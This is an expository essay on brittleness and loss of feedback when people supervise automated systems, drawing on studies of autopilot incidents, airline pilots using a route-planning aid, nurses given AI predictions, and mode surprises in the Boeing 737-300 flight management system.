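# Brittleness and loss of feedback when people supervise autonomous systems

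## How independence makes a machine harder to supervise

A long-standing problem in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, is how to supervise machines that need very little help. An autopilot holds a course for hours, or a control system keeps a chemical plant at the right temperature, while a person sits by in case something goes wrong. This person's job is called supervisory control, which means setting goals for a machine, watching it and intervening, without doing the task by hand. People who own robot vacuum cleaners do a little of this when they start the machine, check on it now and then, and lift it off the fringe of the rug.

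As engineers give a machine more independence, it tends to become harder to supervise, because it may fail abruptly in conditions nobody prepared it for and may give its supervisor less information while it works. Supervision is difficult when the machine works silently for months and then meets something it cannot handle. Frequent, visible failures would at least keep the supervisor alert, and a silent machine would need no supervisor if it never failed.

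### Terms

Brittleness is a sharp drop in a system's performance under conditions its makers did not design or train it for. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, gives the example of telephone software that understands a caller from New York City but fails when a caller from Appalachia says the same sentence.

Feedback is information that reaches the supervisor about what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. The lit numbers above a lift door are feedback, and so is the rumble of a kettle, even though nobody designed it as a signal. Observability is how easily a supervisor can work out the machine's present state and next actions from that feedback, and a lack of it is called opacity. A washing machine with a display that reads "rinse, 14 minutes" is more observable than one with a single red light. Directability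 is how easily the supervisor can change what the machine is doing, short of switching it off. A washing machine has some directability if its owner can add a forgotten sock or cancel the spin, but none if the owner can only unplug it.

A joint system is the people and machines that do a job together, treated as a single unit that succeeds or fails. A driver with a satellite navigator is one example. If the navigator announces the right exit two seconds too late for a lane change, the driver misses the exit and the joint system fails, even though the device computed the correct route and the driver listened to it.

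### The tasks that automation leaves over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined the operator's role in automated process plants. Designers who think the operator is unreliable try to eliminate him, but they can remove only the tasks they know how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks, and designers may not have planned any support for them. In practice, he monitors the automatic system and takes over when it goes wrong.

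Taking over from an automated system requires hands-on skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. An experienced operator who has only been monitoring may perform like an inexperienced one. He has to wait for the result of each action, and he cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own correction. He also takes over when something is already wrong, so he needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, and he is likely to have neither.

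An operator who takes over also needs to know what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for it. An operator who has been passively watching and must respond to an alarm doesn't have that time. Deeper knowledge of the process, in her account, develops only through use, so classroom teaching can't supply it. She reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

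Vigilance studies have found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making operators keep a log may not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Operators also have trouble checking the computer's decisions, because the plant uses a computer to make certain decisions faster, and on more variables, than a person can. They cannot check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Yet if human judgement was not good enough to make a decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule it.

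Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a hand, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies, and some parts are better supported than others. Laboratory evidence for the limits of vigilance went back to 1950, while her fear about the next generation of operators was a forecast. She was not against automation. She cited work in which people did better by hand on a single control loop, but better with an autopilot in a busier cockpit simulator. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not supply one, and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

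*The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies her point to the discipline of human factors. According to the paper, human factors engineers treat variability in human performance as a liability and try to control it with training, procedures, design and automation, yet few of those remedies would work without that variability.

### Too much automation, or too little feedback

By the end of the 1980s, people commonly blamed accidents in high-risk industry on "overautomation". Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, wrote *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) for a Royal Society meeting, and the society's *Philosophical Transactions* published it in 1990. He agreed that the problems were real but not that overautomation was the cause. He argued that automatic equipment works well under normal conditions but fails to keep people informed while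 it does so. They end up out of the loop, meaning that they have lost touch with the task and are slow to notice or correct a failure.

He asked his readers to imagine a captain who either switches on the autopilot or has the first officer fly by hand. To the captain, both flights are now automatic. Suppose a fault slowly pulls the aircraft to one side. The first officer would probably mention that he keeps having to correct more and more, and wonder aloud why. The autopilot makes the same growing correction without reporting it. The captain has given up the same amount of control in both flights, so the amount of automation cannot explain the difference.

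Two incidents gave the comparison some support. In February 1985 a China Airlines 747 over the Pacific slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The loss would have turned the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot countered it until it could correct no further. The crew then had too little time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet and was badly damaged before they regained control.

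The other incident, which a captain described in a 1987 report to NASA's voluntary safety-reporting system, ended better. His second officer was feeding all three engines from tank number 2 and noticed that the level in tank number 3 was falling. The second officer didn't know what was wrong and said only that something looked odd. The captain sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window, and meanwhile saw that the control wheel had turned to the right. When the first officer disengaged the autopilot, the aircraft tended to roll. Fuel was pouring from the wing, leaving the aircraft about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been holding it level without alerting the crew.

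Norman's third case involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on approach to an airport on Cape Cod, killing the captain. The first officer had called out that they were low and got no answer. He did not realise that the captain was incapacitated, possibly dead. He thought little of the silence because this captain often flew low and hardly ever answered. The captain was also president of the airline and had just hired him. In an earlier simulator study at United Airlines, captains feigned subtle incapacitation during an approach, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. The other crew member needed between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise the problem and correct it.

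This case supports Norman's argument that silence is dangerous whether it comes from a machine or a person. But it also complicates the argument, because his imagined handover to a first officer assumes a colleague who speaks up and a captain who listens, and on Cape Cod neither pilot did so. The autopilot should therefore be compared with a good crew. The handover was also only a thought experiment. Norman planned a formal test, but at the time of writing he had taken part in one informal re-run of the fuel leak in a simulator, where the second officer overlooked the turned control wheel despite having read the incident report.

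The information was technically in the cockpit all along, since an autopilot of that kind physically moves the pilots' own controls, but nobody was paying attention to the wheel. Adding more instruments would not obviously help, and Norman thought alarms that go off at a single fixed threshold made matters worse. He wanted continual, unobtrusive feedback, closer to the chatter of an experienced crew, and admitted that nobody knew how to build it. Any competent programmer could write a monitor for fuel loss or excessive correction, but the next fault would involve a different system and a slightly different anomaly. A warning system that covers only the faults its designers foresaw is therefore brittle in the same way as the machine it monitors.

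He argued that designers leave feedback out because the device does not need it. The engineer's task is complete when the equipment performs its function, and information for the operator looks like an extra.

### From silent correction to sudden handover

Together, Bainbridge's and Norman's arguments describe how a failure develops. As a machine compensates for a growing fault, its corrections hold the readings steady and hide the signs of trouble. Bainbridge wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure until the trend is beyond control. When the machine can no longer correct the fault, control passes to a person who must diagnose it and act on it at the same time, with faded skills and an out-of-date picture of the system.

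Bainbridge wrote that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a monitor has trouble spotting a slow decline. She therefore did not want designers to copy graceful degradation, in which performance declines slowly instead of stopping suddenly, even though it might seem to cure brittleness and a well-known list of human and machine strengths counted it among the human ones. On this view, a sharp drop in performance is tolerable if it is early and obvious.

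### Literal-minded machines

A machine can also do harm while every part of it works as designed. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had been warning of this since 1950, and in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) he considered a machine that plans a war by the rules of a war game. If the rules do not match what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice national survival. He recalled the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps carrying water until the boy nearly drowns.

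A literal-minded machine, in the sense that later writers took from Wiener, acts correctly by its own model of the world but cannot detect when that model is wrong. For example, a thermostat mounted above a radiator registers a warm room and shuts off the heating as it should, leaving the rest of the house cold. Wiener's war machine has a wrong goal rather than wrong information, but in both cases no fault light warns the supervisor, because the machine has no fault of the kind a light could indicate.

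In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, Dekker and Woods (2024) name three properties of a machine that are dangerous in combination. A machine is "wrong" when its action fits its model of the world but not the actual situation. It is "strong" when it has the authority to do much on its own, up to taking control away from the pilots. Pilots grant some of this authority when they select a setting, and designers grant some in advance. The machine is "silent" when it has low observability, meaning that the supervisor cannot readily tell what it is doing, what it will do next or why it acted as it did. Dekker and Woods add that such machines are often difficult to direct, so a supervisor who sees the error may have no quick way to correct it.

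A designer could break the combination by removing any one of its properties. A pilot can overpower a system that is wrong but weak. If the system is wrong and strong but shows plainly what it is doing, the pilot has a chance to stop it in time. The paper's main evidence is the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019, which show that the combination can kill but not how common it is.

### Can better machines make supervision unnecessary?

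All these writers think the sudden handover is a bad arrangement, and so do some of the people who would solve the problem by building a more capable AI. Breaking Defense, a military news site, reported that Igor Cherepinsky, a director of autonomy, considers handing over to a human in an emergency a crutch for programmers who have reached the limits of their AI.

Norman had already given the reasoning behind this first position, that better machines will remove brittleness. He thought the automation of his day had an awkward, intermediate level of intelligence, enough to take over the task but too little to handle every abnormality or give useful ongoing feedback. Designers could make it less intelligent or more so. Norman wrote that equipment would need no operator, and therefore no feedback, if it never failed and could handle every possible situation. The position depends on how close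 engineers can get to building such equipment. It has some support, since Norman noted that accident rates had fallen as automation spread through airliners, though this was a correlation that people usually took for cause and effect.

When a machine-learning vision system fails to read a road sign behind a branch, Cummings reports, many engineers say they just need more examples of such signs. She doubts that this is practical, since each new sensor or condition requires more data. Her examples come from systems of 2021 and earlier, so their failures are a poor guide to what later systems can do. Her doubt about the method has held up better, because filling the known gaps does not reveal how many unknown ones are left.

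The second position is that some brittleness is unavoidable, so designers have to build supervision in from the start. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, made this case in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), arguing mainly from a trade-off between optimality and resilience. An algorithm can be optimal only for situations that its designers understand and have modelled completely. Fitting a system closely to those situations improves its performance in them but may leave it less able to adapt to surprises, which the board regarded as inevitable. There is a related trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness. A planning program saves computation by relying on assumptions, but those assumptions can make it literal-minded, unable to detect that the situation has changed.

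The board also observed that users push each new capability to its limits. Planners had expected to keep 20 drone patrols in the air, but demand grew to 85 around the clock. A single patrol could have 170 people supporting it.

The board did not recommend less automation. It found that proven functions were underused, including automatic take-off and landing and automatic return to base after a loss of communications, and it thought that automating take-off and landing could cut the cost of operating the Predator drone by 30 percent. A later study by the Defense Science Board again found both substantial benefits and potential perils. In the 2012 report, the board objected to treating autonomy as a property of the vehicle. It argued that no machine is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is, and that every autonomous system is a joint system of people and machines.

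Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), took up the board's report and separated two meanings of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is the ability to manage without help, and self-directedness is freedom from outside control. People who give much freedom to a machine with little ability trust it too much. A machine with much ability and little freedom is underused, as happened with early Mars rovers that a large team of engineers micromanaged. Bradshaw and colleagues expect trouble even when a machine has plenty of both, because the people around it often cannot understand or predict it. They add that self-sufficiency always depends on the situation. Software may run very well without supervision inside its competence envelope, the range of circumstances its designers had in mind, and fail badly just outside it.

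They also argue that full autonomy would not end the need for collaboration, and making machines more capable does not by itself resolve this concern. A colleague who can do every task alone but cannot coordinate is a burden to a team whose goals keep shifting. They allow exceptions, such as some manufacturing jobs.

Both documents support their claims with examples, and neither reports a test of them. David Woods co-wrote *Seven Deadly Myths* and *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, and the board's report cites his earlier work several times. The three sources are therefore not independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

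If better machines remove brittleness, failures should become rarer as capability grows, regardless of what supervisors can see. If some brittleness always remains, each advance should bring new failures at the limits of what the machine can now do, and their outcomes should depend on what a supervisor can observe and change in the time available. Failures could also become rarer but harder to handle because supervisors get less practice, as Bainbridge predicted in her final irony.

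## Pilots and nurses given advice by a system that is sometimes wrong

A system that only gives advice looks safer than one that acts, because a bad suggestion does no harm until a person accepts it. A route planner cannot turn the aircraft, and a program that predicts which patients are about to deteriorate cannot give them a drug. In Dekker and Woods's terms, such a system may be wrong and silent, but it is weak. In *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) describe keeping an expert in the loop to make the final decision as the typical "safety valve" for a brittle decision aid.

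An expert's supervision protects against the system's errors only if the expert judges the problem as well with the advice as without it. The same three researchers had used their own flight-planning tool to test this with airline pilots a few years earlier.

### Three versions of a route planner

Airliners rarely follow their original flight plans exactly. When an unforecast storm develops, an airport closes a runway or a passenger falls ill, the crew has to find another route. Air traffic controllers help, as do the airline's dispatchers, who plan and follow its flights from the ground. The crew has many routes to choose from, because aircraft fly along a network of airways between fixed navigation points and can use each airway at several altitudes. A good route avoids dangerous weather without wasting time or fuel.

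In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) had 30 airline pilots do this job on a desktop computer with two screens. One screen showed a map of the United States with the aircraft, its route and the weather, either current or forecast for an hour ahead. The other listed the legs of the route and compared up to four routes by arrival time, distance and fuel remaining.

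Ten pilots used a sketching version. They drew a route by clicking on one navigation point after another, and the computer worked out the fuel, the times and the best altitudes. Another ten had an on-request version, which added a route search. The pilot set a destination and the most turbulence and rain he would accept, and the computer looked for the shortest route within those limits. The last ten had an automatic version, which included both tools and also proposed a route, without being asked, as soon as it detected a problem with the original one. Its default limits were no turbulence and no rain.

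The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown commercially for 9,300 hours on average. Each session took about three hours, half of it training. After the training, all the pilots replanned four flights in the same order while thinking aloud.

All three versions offered the same weather data, and pilots using the automatic version could ignore its proposal and draw their own routes, so the tool was highly directable. Its weakness was that the search treated forecasts as fact. It could find the shortest route around a storm's forecast position but could not allow for the storm turning up somewhere else. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, the designers, Smith, McCoy and colleagues, started from the premise that such a system's knowledge is likely to be incomplete for any complex real-world task.

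### Flights on which the search helped

On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, a solid line of thunderstorms lay across the route. A northern detour had tailwinds and a southern one had headwinds, but the southern detour was tempting because the storm cell there looked smaller. Four of the ten pilots with the sketching version went south, on routes that used about 3 percent more fuel and took about eight minutes longer than the northern one. All ten pilots with the automatic version went north, as did nine of the ten with the on-request version.

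Three of the sketching pilots never displayed the winds. The pilots with the on-request version were less thorough, since only three of the ten displayed the winds, but the computer found the northern route for them anyway. On this flight, the advice made up for the pilots' incomplete checks, as its designers had hoped.

Results were more mixed for a flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. All 30 pilots went north of the storms. Nine of the ten pilots in each group with a search function took the computer's route, which passed fairly close to the storm. Only two of the sketching pilots chose that route, and six stayed farther north. The difference was statistically significant.

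Layton and colleagues traced the difference between the groups to a single decision. A pilot sketching a northern route had to choose whether to start turning towards the destination after a navigation point labelled DPR or carry on along the north side of the storm. To decide, he had to zoom in on the map, where he could see that the shorter leg passed close to the forecast storm. The sketching pilots then began to wonder aloud what would happen if the storm moved further north. Eighteen of the 20 pilots with a search function never faced this choice. They looked at a finished route on the national map, saw that it cleared the storm, and accepted it.

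Nobody flew a bad route on this occasion, and the researchers regarded both northern options as reasonable. Sketching also had a drawback, since two of the pilots who did it left the original route later than they should have and used more fuel. But the search function had removed the step at which pilots considered whether the forecast might be wrong. The researchers hadn't predicted this for the Portland flight, and they admitted that they, like the pilots with the automatic version, hadn't thought through what an uncertain forecast would mean there.

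### Cheyenne to San Antonio

For another flight, the researchers chose weather to make the computer give poor advice. The aircraft was two minutes out of Cheyenne on its way to San Antonio. Thunderstorms were scattered over a wide area ahead, with tops between 28,000 and 43,000 feet. The aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000 feet. The storms were forecast to move north and slightly east.

A pilot could detour to the east or the west. The eastern route ran between two large, severe storm cells and very close to the forecast position of an intense cell. Summer thunderstorms in Texas are volatile, so the two cells might well have merged and closed the gap. The western route had some turbulence near the end but was the better choice.

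With its default limits, the computer recommended the eastern route, because the gap between the storms met those limits in the forecast and the search could not account for the chance that the gap would close. The western route was better but broke the limits. A pilot could get the computer to propose it with one adjustment, changing the limits to allow light turbulence and light rain.

When the flight appeared on the screen, the researchers told the pilots with the automatic version that the computer had suggested a route based on no turbulence and no rain, and that they could accept it or develop their own. The researchers thus gave the search criteria but did not mention that the search treated the forecast as certain, which was what the pilots most needed to know to judge the route.

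Four of the ten pilots with the automatic version chose the eastern route, as did three of the ten with the on-request version and one of the ten who could only sketch.

One of the four, A9, began by comparing the suggested route with the original one, before looking at any weather. He then sketched a western route and checked it for turbulence. The display showed moderate turbulence predicted up to 29,000 feet over the last third of the flight, so he rejected that route and took the computer's. In the debriefing, he said he would prefer the western one.

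Pilot C8, who had the on-request version, handled the same problem differently. He asked for a route with no turbulence or rain, and the computer gave him the eastern one. He too sketched a western route and found turbulence on one leg, but he avoided it by raising the altitude of that leg. After studying the weather trends for some time, he decided to go west, and noted that he might have to change the plan as the storms developed.

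Both pilots had the information they needed, and both had a western route on the screen. A9 discarded that route because of the turbulence. Psychologists call this elimination by aspects, which means rejecting an option because it fails on one criterion, without comparing the options as a whole. Several pilots with the automatic version did the same. After rejecting the western route, they saw no other plausible alternative, so they fell back on the route that had been there from the start. They showed no sign of having considered how uncertain the weather around that route was.

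### More than blind trust

Layton and colleagues thought "overreliance", a common label for this behaviour, was too shallow to explain what the pilots did or to help a designer. On the San Antonio flight, nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version, the group that made the poor choice most often, worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the sketching pilots and three of those with the on-request version. Pilots who trusted the system blindly would have accepted its proposal without looking at anything else. The early suggestion seems to have changed how closely they examined each route, since they tested the western route and rejected it for a fault but accepted the eastern one by default.

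Working by hand did not protect everyone either. The sketching pilot who took the eastern route built it one leg at a time, choosing each next point because it was farther from the nearest storm, and never compared east with west overall. He also planned the first part of the flight while looking at the forecast map, which showed storms south of Pueblo, Colorado, when he needed the current map, which showed none. Like A9, he said in the debriefing that west was clearly better. Another sketching pilot went all the way round the eastern side of the storms and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route required. The researchers did not include him in their count of poor plans because they counted only the eastern route between the storms.

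Because of these cases, the researchers rejected the simple rule that designers should avoid excessive automation to keep people involved. People who were involved did not always search more widely or even find an acceptable route.

The evidence that the advice did harm is weaker than the evidence that it changed how pilots worked. Layton and colleagues end their paper by saying that the design could induce 40 percent of pilots to choose a poor plan. But 10 percent chose the same route with no suggestion, so the automatic version can account for at most the other 30 points, or three pilots. They report no significance test for this difference. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives roughly a 30 percent chance of a gap at least that large between two groups of ten if the version of the tool made no difference. The results from Portland are much firmer, and so is the account of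 what each version led pilots to look at, but no pilot got into trouble on that flight.

The fourth flight, from Albuquerque to New Orleans, suggests that the effect depends on the problem. There was one storm, near Dallas, and few sensible ways round it. Going north saved three minutes and about 2 percent of the fuel, while going south followed the pilots' usual rule of passing upwind of a storm. Seven pilots with the automatic version took the computer's northern route, compared with five in each of the other groups, a difference that could easily be chance. A third of all the pilots went south and accepted the extra fuel use for the sake of safety. The researchers did not think either choice was objectively right.

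### Dispatchers

The 1997 paper covers 30 pilots and 27 dispatchers, but only the dispatchers seem to be new evidence. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, which reports on the dispatchers alone, describes their experiment as identical to an earlier study of 30 pilots, so the pilots in the 1997 paper appear to be the ones from that study.

Smith and colleagues concluded from both groups that a suggestion can significantly affect a person's decision when it arrives early in his own evaluation of the problem. It influences how he assesses the situation as well as how he compares the solutions. A9 saw a recommended route before he had formed any view of the weather, and he did his later checking with that route in mind.

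The finding also weakens the idea that the expert is an independent safeguard. If a machine and a person each miss one problem in ten, and their errors are unrelated, together they miss one in a hundred. But if the machine's answer shapes what the person notices, the person will tend to miss the same problems, and together they will miss more than one in a hundred.

The work comes from the same school of thought as several of the arguments for joint systems. Layton did the pilot experiment for his dissertation at Ohio State University, and David Woods was on his committee. Still, the experiment could have contradicted the theory, and on the Oakland flight the version that did the most for the pilot gave the best results.

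### Criticising the person's plan

Layton and colleagues suggested having the computer display its best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot would have to look at the data to choose between them. They also considered a warning for routes that passed too close to a developing storm. They had not tested either idea, and they warned that pilots might fixate on the computer's options and miss a better route that it had not shown.

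Another approach is a critiquing system, in which the person makes a plan first and the computer then comments on it. According to a 2003 report from DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, such a program takes in the problem and the user's partial or finished solution and returns a critique. The report describes this as well suited to open-ended work, where designers cannot supply the computer with complete knowledge, or where users don't want to hand over the decision. A spelling checker works roughly like this, since it can find a misspelt word without any information about what the letter ought to say.

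On the Oakland flight, a critic could have pointed out the headwinds only after a pilot drew the southern route. The pilot would have studied the weather for himself first and still benefited from the computer's thoroughness.

The San Antonio case would have been harder for a critiquing system. If the system relied on forecasts as heavily as the flight-planning tool did, it might flag turbulence when a pilot drew the western route, and a pilot who rejects options for a single fault might then choose the eastern one. If he drew the eastern route first, the system would flag nothing, and he could easily take that as approval. Critiquing lets people form a view before the machine can influence it, but it does not fix brittleness in the underlying model.

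Before a transfusion, blood bank laboratory staff may need to identify antibodies in the patient's blood that would attack the donor's red cells. They do this by elimination, comparing how the patient's blood reacts with a set of sample cells, and a slip can lead them to rule out the wrong antibody. In *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1996) studied the mistakes technologists make in this work and alternative software designs for reducing them.

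In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues compared technologists who used a critiquing system with others who had no decision support. Across four cases, those who used the system misdiagnosed significantly less often.

That is good evidence that a critic can help. It does not show that a critic is better than an assistant that answers first, because the control group had no assistant. The flight-planning experiment can't show this either, since none of its versions criticised a pilot's route. The best argument for critiquing over early advice therefore combines two separate findings, that early suggestions alter people's judgement and that critiques reduce their errors. The combination is plausible, but neither experiment tested it directly.

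A critic also depends on its designers having predicted the user's mistakes, as Layton and colleagues pointed out about any tool meant to protect people from their own errors. Norman described the same difficulty with fault monitors, whose designers must predict the aircraft's faults rather than the pilot's mistakes.

### Nurses with AI predictions

The flight-planning tool used hand-written rules and a search procedure, so its lessons may not apply to systems that learn from data. Morey, Rayo and colleagues examined this question in a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*. Their participants, mostly nursing students with a few licensed nurses, reviewed past patient cases and judged whether each patient was heading for an emergency. They had help from AI that combined predictions with explanations in several different ways.

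With every form of help, the participants did better when the algorithm was most accurate and worse when it was most misleading. Explanations did not remove the harm. An explanation directs attention to the evidence that led to the algorithm's conclusion, and it usually leaves out anything the algorithm did not account for. In principle, it should still let a nurse see that a prediction rests on the wrong evidence, much as a pilot could have discounted the eastern route if the tool had shown that it treated the forecast as certain.

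Because the study used students, its result may not hold for experienced nurses, who might resist bad predictions better. The pilots' results give little support for this. The pilots were highly experienced, and Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between their performance and the amount or type of flying they had done, although with groups of ten they would have detected only a strong one.

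### What hard cases can prove

Both experiments are open to the objection that the researchers picked cases in which the machine was wrong. San Antonio was one flight in four, but that doesn't imply that a quarter of the tool's routes would have been poor in airline service. The experiment measured the share of pilots who accept bad advice when they get it, not the share of flights on which they would get it.

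Choosing hard cases was still a sensible way to look for this problem. If bad advice is rare, a test on ordinary flights would need a very large number of flights to include any, and a smaller test would make the tool look excellent. The San Antonio weather was also realistic, since the researchers based it on data from the National Center for Atmospheric Research. Morey and colleagues recommend testing people and AI together on cases that range from those the algorithm handles well to those it handles badly. This measures both the gain and the loss, but not how often each kind of case occurs in a hospital.

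Whether a person does better with the advice or alone depends on how often the advice is wrong and how bad each kind of error is. The automatic version prevented about four wasteful routes per ten pilots on the Oakland flight and added about three poor ones on the San Antonio flight. If the two kinds of error were equally bad, pilots would do better with the tool unless more than half of its advice was poor. If flying between two growing storms were a hundred times worse than losing eight minutes, they would do better without it once about one suggestion in 75 was poor. Both thresholds are only illustrations, because each group had just ten pilots.

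The harm may be larger or smaller in real flights than it was in the laboratory. The pilots had used the tool for only an hour and a half. With months of use, they might have learned to distrust it around volatile storms, or many good routes in a row might have made them check less. They had no colleague to question their choice, whereas a real crew could have discussed it with a dispatcher. But they had time to draw and compare several routes, which pilots with a storm ahead often lack. Layton and colleagues thought that time pressure would make sketching routes more burdensome, and it would presumably also make a ready-made route more attractive.

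## Airline pilots surprised by their own autopilots

The flight management system in a modern airliner can both propose a detour and fly it, whereas the route planner in Layton and colleagues' experiment could only propose one. Pilots can program the system to follow a path from take-off through landing, and they supervise it while it flies.

*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) describes the system in the Boeing 737-300. The pilot can enter targets, such as an altitude, heading or speed, in two places. A panel of knobs and buttons takes single targets and suits quick changes near an airport. A keyboard with a small screen takes a sequence of targets, which the computer then follows without further input.

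The pilot also selects a mode, which determines how the system reaches a target. To descend at a set speed, for example, one mode leaves the engines at idle and holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose, so the aircraft comes down as steeply as that speed requires. Another mode holds a fixed rate of descent and controls the speed with engine thrust. The two descents can look very different even when the target altitude and speed are the same. Sarter and Woods counted at least five ways to change altitude.

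The pilot finds out which modes are active by reading the mode annunciations, short text labels on the display that shows whether the nose is up or down and whether the wings are level.

### Modes that change without a command

Many machines have modes, and the same action can have different effects in each. Typing a password with Caps Lock on by accident is a mode error, an action that would have been right in another mode. A keyboard stays in its mode until someone presses Caps Lock, but a flight management system also changes modes when no one has just told it to.

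Some of these mode changes are routine, such as the switch from climbing to holding altitude when the aircraft reaches its target. Others protect the aircraft: if a pilot selects too steep a climb and the speed starts to fall, the system abandons the selected climb rate and switches to a mode that keeps the speed safe. The aircraft's climb may then change dramatically even though nobody has touched the controls.

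An automation surprise occurs when a machine does something its supervisor did not expect and cannot immediately explain. HindSight (2012), an aviation safety magazine, described two pilots who looked at each other and asked, "Did you make it do that?" after watching their aircraft suddenly level off.

An expected change that doesn't happen can be just as surprising. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) gives the example of Korean Air Lines flight 007, which Soviet forces shot down in 1983. Barshi, a NASA researcher, thinks part of the likely cause was that the pilots did not notice their Boeing 747 was still holding a heading and had never switched to its navigation mode.

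Pilots therefore need mode awareness, the ability to keep track of what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next. Barshi compares their job to supervising a coffee maker through the night. The supervisor would have to know every stage of brewing and when each should begin, and might set an alarm to wake just before each one.

### What pilots reported

In the 1980s, Earl Wiener, who studied airline cockpits, asked Boeing 757 pilots about their automation. About 55 percent of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still surprised them, and about 20 percent agreed that they did not understand all its modes and features.

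Sarter and Woods asked 737-300 pilots at one airline to rate the same two statements and got similar ratings. They also asked the pilots to describe surprises they had experienced. Of 887 pilots, 135 replied. They had flown the aircraft for 944 hours on average.

The pilots sent in 54 reports of trouble entering data. Many of these problems arose because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, and an entry that worked in one could be invalid in another. Another 38 reports were about how the computer calculated and flew a descent, and 28 were about mode changes that the pilots had not commanded.

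In one incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew complied but did not change the cruise altitude stored in the computer. When the aircraft reached the descent point shown on the display, it stayed level. By the time the pilots worked out why, the speed had fallen from 280 knots to 190. After they started the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its calculated path, and the aircraft reached its maximum permitted speed.

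The survey shows what kinds of surprise occur but not how often. Only 15 percent of the pilots replied, and those with a notable surprise to report may have been more likely to reply. Sarter and Woods therefore also watched ten crews learn to fly the 737-300, over 15 simulator sessions. The crews picked up the basic operations in the first few sessions. Later, most of their mistakes and questions involved how the parts of the system worked together. A pilot might correctly describe what the automatic throttle does in a normal take-off but be unable to apply that knowledge when he had to abandon a take-off.

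### Twenty pilots on a flight to San Francisco

For their next study, Sarter and Woods recruited 20 airline pilots to fly a simulated 737-300 from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown airliners with computer displays for about 1,000 hours on average, and the other six were about to finish their training on the 737-300. An instructor acted as both co-pilot and air traffic controller, while an observer sat behind them with a list of what to look for. The researchers used the earlier reports to choose the events of the hour-long flight. They also questioned each pilot during the flight, mostly when he was not busy.

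Fewer than six of the pilots had trouble with any of several routine tasks, such as changing the route or building a holding pattern. The pilots did much worse when the researchers asked about unusual situations.

One question concerned the automatic throttle, which pushes the throttle levers forward at the start of a take-off. The display then reads "N1", a measure of engine speed. At 64 knots the mode changes without a command, the display reads "THR HOLD", and the levers now stay where the pilot puts them. A pilot who has to stop at 40 knots, before this change, must disconnect the automatic throttle, because it will push the levers forward again if he only pulls them back.

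Before take-off, the researchers asked the 20 pilots how they would abort at 40 knots. Sixteen did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttle. Three of them realised their omission when asked about it directly. Two others suggested holding the levers back by hand, but the researchers doubted they would think of this in a real take-off if they did not expect the levers to move. Four pilots gave the right answer at once, but one of them believed he was just following standard procedure and did not know what would happen if he left the throttle connected.

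The researchers also asked what the pilots would do if a controller told them to change heading and altitude because of other traffic during the final approach. In this phase, the aircraft follows one radio beam to the centre of the runway and another, the glideslope, down to it, using a mode that is hard to leave. Three pilots knew all three ways of leaving the mode. Seven knew none, and another seven suggested at least one way that would work and at least one that would not. Six thought they could press the same button again, which does nothing, and a pilot trying to avoid a collision would not have time to find that out.

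This is a failure of directability as well as of knowledge. In the earlier survey, a crew described receiving nearly the same instruction on a real flight. They tried two other modes, but neither would engage, so they turned off all the automatic flight systems.

The researchers also cut off the glideslope signal during the approach, at about 3,000 feet. The glideslope indicator and the bars that guide the pilot disappeared from the main display, but the aircraft kept descending at the same rate. A warning flag appeared only on a standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking directly at the main display. An airliner descending at a typical rate reaches the runway from that height in about four minutes. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing an indication is a poor way to signal a fault.

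The evidence on this event is weaker than on the others. Nobody timed how long each pilot took to notice. When the researchers asked what losing the signal would mean, 54 percent answered correctly for a failure at that height and 15 percent for one below 1,500 feet. Those percentages fit 13 pilots better than 20, so some pilots may not have faced the failure.

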